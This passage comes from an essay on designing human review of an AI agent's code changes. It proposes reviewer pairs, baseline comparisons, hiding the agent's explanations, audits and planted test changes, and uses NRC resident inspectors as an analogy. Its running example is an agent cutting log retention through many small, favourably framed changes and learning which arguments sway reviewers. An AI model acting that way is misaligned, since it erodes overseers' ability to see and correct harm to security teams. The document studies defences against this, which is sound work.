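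The organisation can make it harder for reviewers to rely on each other by hiding each verdict until both have decided. It can also give them different questions. Carl, the newcomer, could judge what the change does on its own, while Ana compares it with earlier changes she has seen. Neither can then assume that the other has covered their part. But nobody double-checks either answer, so the organisation loses some of the protection that a second reader should provide.

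Pairs also refuse more harmless changes. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them and either can block a change, the pair refuses nearly 10%.

### Comparing the system with a fixed baseline

In a cumulative review, someone who approved none of the individual changes compares the current system with an approved baseline. Version histories make this easy to set up, because the platform can produce a diff between any two versions. After every six changes, for example, the reviewer would compare the current settings with the company's last approved baseline, without seeing the agent's explanations of the changes in between.

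This reviewer can't refuse changes that the platform has already merged, so they need the power to stop further changes to the log settings until someone has either restored the old value or approved the total reduction. If they could only write a report, the agent might make several more cuts before anyone read it.

The interval between checks determines how much drift builds up before a check can catch it. If the agent makes 10% cuts from a baseline of 90 days, a check after six changes finds that the servers keep 48 days of logs, while a check after three finds 66. If it makes 3% cuts, a check after six changes finds 75 days, which is within the 20% tolerance, so the drift isn't caught until the next check, at 62 days. For a simple number, the platform can avoid this delay by displaying the baseline next to every diff, so that a reviewer looking at a cut from 35 days to 31 also sees "baseline: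 90".

When no metric shows the harm, someone still has to look at the system as a whole, and reading the entire cumulative diff is rarely practical. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request in April 2026 changed 61 lines, so fifty of that size would total about 3,000 lines. It is better to test what the system can still do, for example by asking the security team to trace a sign-in from two months ago. This also reveals the combined effect of several small reductions, such as shorter log retention and fewer servers that keep logs.

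Such tests still cover only what someone thought to measure. A company that regularly tests its investigations but never tries to restore a backup will miss a slow decline in its backups. The reviewer can cover more by choosing one or two extra tests each time, ideally with ideas from people who use the system but don't run the agent.

The people who would suffer from a bad result are well placed to set the baseline. For log retention, that means the security team, rather than the agent or the manager who pays for storage. The security team should also approve any new baseline and compare it with both the original 90 and the latest baseline. Otherwise the company could repeat the same problem more slowly by approving a modest reduction each year.

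### A record that the reviewers keep

The next reviewer also needs to know why earlier reviewers agreed or refused. For each decision, the platform can record the old and new values, and the reviewer could add the verdict, a one-sentence reason and any condition, such as "no further cuts without asking the security team". The agent shouldn't write the reasons or be able to edit the record, since its summary would reintroduce its framing.

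To avoid deferring to colleagues' earlier approvals, a fresh reviewer should look at the change first, then read the record of those approvals before deciding.

An agent that can see earlier refusals in the record can stop repeating bad proposals, but if it sees every reason, it may also learn which arguments work on which reviewer. The organisation could tell the agent why a particular proposal failed and keep the other entries private.

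If the record fails, it will most likely be because reviewers leave it empty. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and people approved about half without any comment. Requiring a written reason every time would therefore ask reviewers there to write much more than they already did. The organisation could require reasons only for refusals, conditions and changes to settings that have a baseline.

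Software could also carry information from one change to the next and remind reviewers of earlier decisions, provided that the proposer doesn't control it.

### Reading the change before the explanation

A fresh reviewer can limit the effect of framing by looking at the change before reading what the agent says about it:

1. The platform shows the diff and a short note by the security team on what the setting is for. It hides the agent's title, description and code comments.
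2. The reviewer writes one sentence about what the change does and what could go wrong.
3. The platform reveals the agent's explanation, and the reviewer compares the two before approving or refusing.

For the cut from 81 days to 73, the reviewer might write "investigators lose another eight days of evidence". Compared with that sentence, the agent's description, "trim unused logs to reduce storage costs", looks incomplete. The platform should keep what the reviewer wrote, because people may otherwise forget their first concern after reading a good explanation.

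In a staggered pair, this task suits the newer reviewer. The more experienced one has probably read so many of the agent's reasons that hiding the latest ones would make little difference.

The method takes time, especially on large changes, where a description helps the reviewer navigate. It also doesn't reveal a trend, since the diff still shows only eight days. RobotCorp's safety case includes such a first reading, but there is no evidence yet that it works. Judging by the experiment on AI-written assertions, hiding the explanation might mainly make reviewers less confident, which is useful if they respond by asking someone.

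### Audits, displays and planted changes

An organisation also needs to notice when its reviewers have stopped checking changes properly. Yu and colleagues recommend three measures for this, though they didn't test any of them.

In a streak audit, a second person re-examines a long run of approvals by the same reviewer. It is hard to decide how long a run should trigger an audit. In the GitHub data, reviewers requested changes in 11.2% of reviews in the first tenth of their histories and 5.6% in the last tenth. At the lower rate, 20 reviews in a row would include no requests for changes about 32% of the time by chance (0.944²⁰ ≈ 0.32), so auditing every such run would mostly examine people who had done nothing unusual. Reviewers could also avoid audits by occasionally sending back a change over a typo.

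For decomposition, it makes more sense to count approvals of the same kind of change. Twelve successive cuts to log retention are worth a second look even if the reviewer was right to approve nearly everything else. The auditor should then compare the combined change with the baseline, because each diff looks harmless on its own and the auditor would probably approve it again.

Yu and colleagues also suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, along with data on defects found later. This could help someone who has relaxed without noticing. But if a reviewer sees 25 changes a month and approves about 35% of them, the standard error of that rate is almost 10 percentage points, so a monthly graph would rise and fall a lot by chance. The defect data would also look reassuring in the log example, since a shorter log doesn't cause an error message.

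The remaining suggestion is to limit one reviewer's share of an agent's changes. In the GitHub data, 52 of the 400 repeat reviewers wrote at least 50 reviews each. A 25% limit requires at least four reviewers, but it doesn't limit anyone's workload, because a quarter of the changes triples when the agent produces three times as many. A limit on reviews per day would protect reviewers' attention more directly.

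Planted changes directly measure how well reviewers detect bad changes. Someone other than the proposer prepares a change that reviewers should refuse and puts it in the queue. If they approve it, the platform stops it from taking effect. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same principle, whereas Mitchell and colleagues only proposed it.

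To reliably detect a fall in the hit rate from 60% to 40%, a company needs nearly 100 planted changes in each period. If one change in 50 is a test, that takes nearly 5,000 changes per period. In April 2026, He and colleagues recorded about 44 pull requests per active developer a month. At that pace, ten developers would take about eleven months to produce 5,000 changes. A company can therefore use planted changes to check whether a large group of reviewers is getting worse, but it can learn little from them about one person.

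A single planted change also doesn't test whether reviewers notice a slow trend. To test that, the organisation has to plant a sequence of changes, such as twelve small cuts to a setting on a test server, mixed in with real work over several weeks. It should plant harmless sequences too, to find out how often reviewers object without good reason.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long combined continuing and fresh inspectors. It typically has two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). They serve as the continuing reviewers, living near the plant and coming to know it well. The NRC limits how long they may stay and also sends in people from outside.

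An earlier edition of the NRC's inspection manual set the maximum stay at seven years (NRC, 2013). The Commission approved an increase to ten years in September 2025. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) gives the reason as "continued difficulty in staffing" the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) adds that the jobs were hard to fill because inspectors had to move at least every seven years. In June 2026 the NRC also added the ten-year maximum to its manual for nuclear fuel facilities (*Change Notice 26-028*, NRC, 2026).

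NRC OIG (2025), from the agency's internal watchdog, explains that the limit exists to protect inspectors' objectivity. But the Commission did not base its extension of the limit on evidence that inspectors stay objective for ten years. It asked staff to assess later how the change had affected recruitment and retention, but not whether inspectors had begun to miss more problems. The ten-year figure therefore doesn't indicate how long a code reviewer should serve.

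Under a 2024 revision, senior managers may also make an exception to the limit and give an inspector another tour at the same plant, even immediately after the first. They consider whether other qualified candidates are available and whether the plant's senior leadership has changed. NRC OIG found that the new rule didn't fit well with the older guidance on objectivity, although it didn't find that the assignment it had investigated broke the rules.

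NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* provides several outside checks on resident inspectors. They spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Their line managers observe each of them at work at least once a year, where practicable, and check, among other things, whether the inspector verifies the plant's information independently. Senior regional managers should also visit every site at least once every two years. A software company could copy the week at another site by having its log reviewer spend a week on another team's settings while a colleague covers the usual work.

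The NRC's rules for fuel facilities also include an overlap, normally about three months, between the incoming and outgoing resident inspectors (NRC, 2026). During that time, the outgoing inspector can pass on things nobody has written down, such as which pump the operators worry about.

Two features would work badly in code review. Senior NRC managers ask the plant's managers for feedback about the inspectors. That can expose an unfair inspector, but it also gives the people under inspection some influence over who inspects them. The manual also tells line managers to make sure inspectors do not track or chart minor issues. This may keep inspectors focused on serious risks, and NRC's *Plant Status* (2026) does say they should be aware of "potential adverse trends". But a code reviewer under the same rule couldn't keep a running total of twelve small cuts to the logs.

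The NRC also monitors how well it maintains the mix. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that the measure for objectivity through diverse experience was red, which the agency attributed to a government shutdown. The measure for continuity of staffing was yellow because seven resident offices had fallen below 90% staffed. Even an agency dedicated to inspection can find it hard to keep posts filled and outside visits on schedule.

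The NRC is now shifting the balance towards its resident inspectors. They may stay longer, while inspections by regional teams are becoming smaller and less frequent, partly to save on travel and staff. Under the NRC's 2026 instructions to staff, the team that examines how a plant finds and corrects its own problems will come every three years and have two fewer members. Nilsen reports that an internal proposal would cut total inspection hours by 40%. When money or people are short, outside visits may be the easiest part of a mixed arrangement to cut, because the resident inspectors remain and the plant still looks supervised.

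None of this shows that combining permanent and rotating inspectors finds more faults than using either alone. Resident inspectors also don't approve a plant's actions one by one, so they never face the kind of queue that a reviewer at an approval gate does.

### How much review people have time for

The review queue limits every arrangement described here. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

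The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the measure misses many defects, which would probably include a shorter log. The data also come from one company with unusually generous access to AI tools, so other companies may face a smaller increase.

That company would need about 1.5 times as much human review as it had in April 2026 (1/0.68) to have one person review every change, and nearly three times as much to have two. These figures are rough because some pull requests already had several reviewers, but reviewing every change in pairs still looks unrealistic.

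The reviewing time is more manageable for a short list of important settings. The table compares arrangements for twelve changes, assuming for illustration that a cumulative review takes as long as three ordinary reviews. The actual time would depend heavily on the system.

| Arrangement for twelve changes | Time, in ordinary reviews |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12 |
| One reviewer, and a fresh reader for every third change | 16 |
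| One reviewer, and a cumulative review after every six changes | 18 |
| Staggered pair | 24 |
| Staggered pair, and a cumulative review after every six changes | 30 |

If 5% of the company's changes affected such settings, having two people review each of those changes would add about 10% to its total number of human reviews. Out of every 100 changes, five would need ten reviews in total, instead of the three or four they would get at the current average.

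The organisation can also save effort by adding checks only when a measure crosses a set threshold. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) sets a minimum level of inspection for every plant and adds more when findings or performance indicators cross a threshold. For the logs, one reviewer could handle routine changes until retention had fallen 10% below the baseline. The next cut would then need a second reviewer and a cumulative review.

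The platform should decide which changes get the extra checks based on the files they affect, not on their descriptions, which the agent writes. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the list of protected files. The list will still have gaps. For example, a clean-up job in an unrelated folder could delete old logs every night without changing the retention setting, and the company might find out only when someone tries to trace a sign-in from two months ago.
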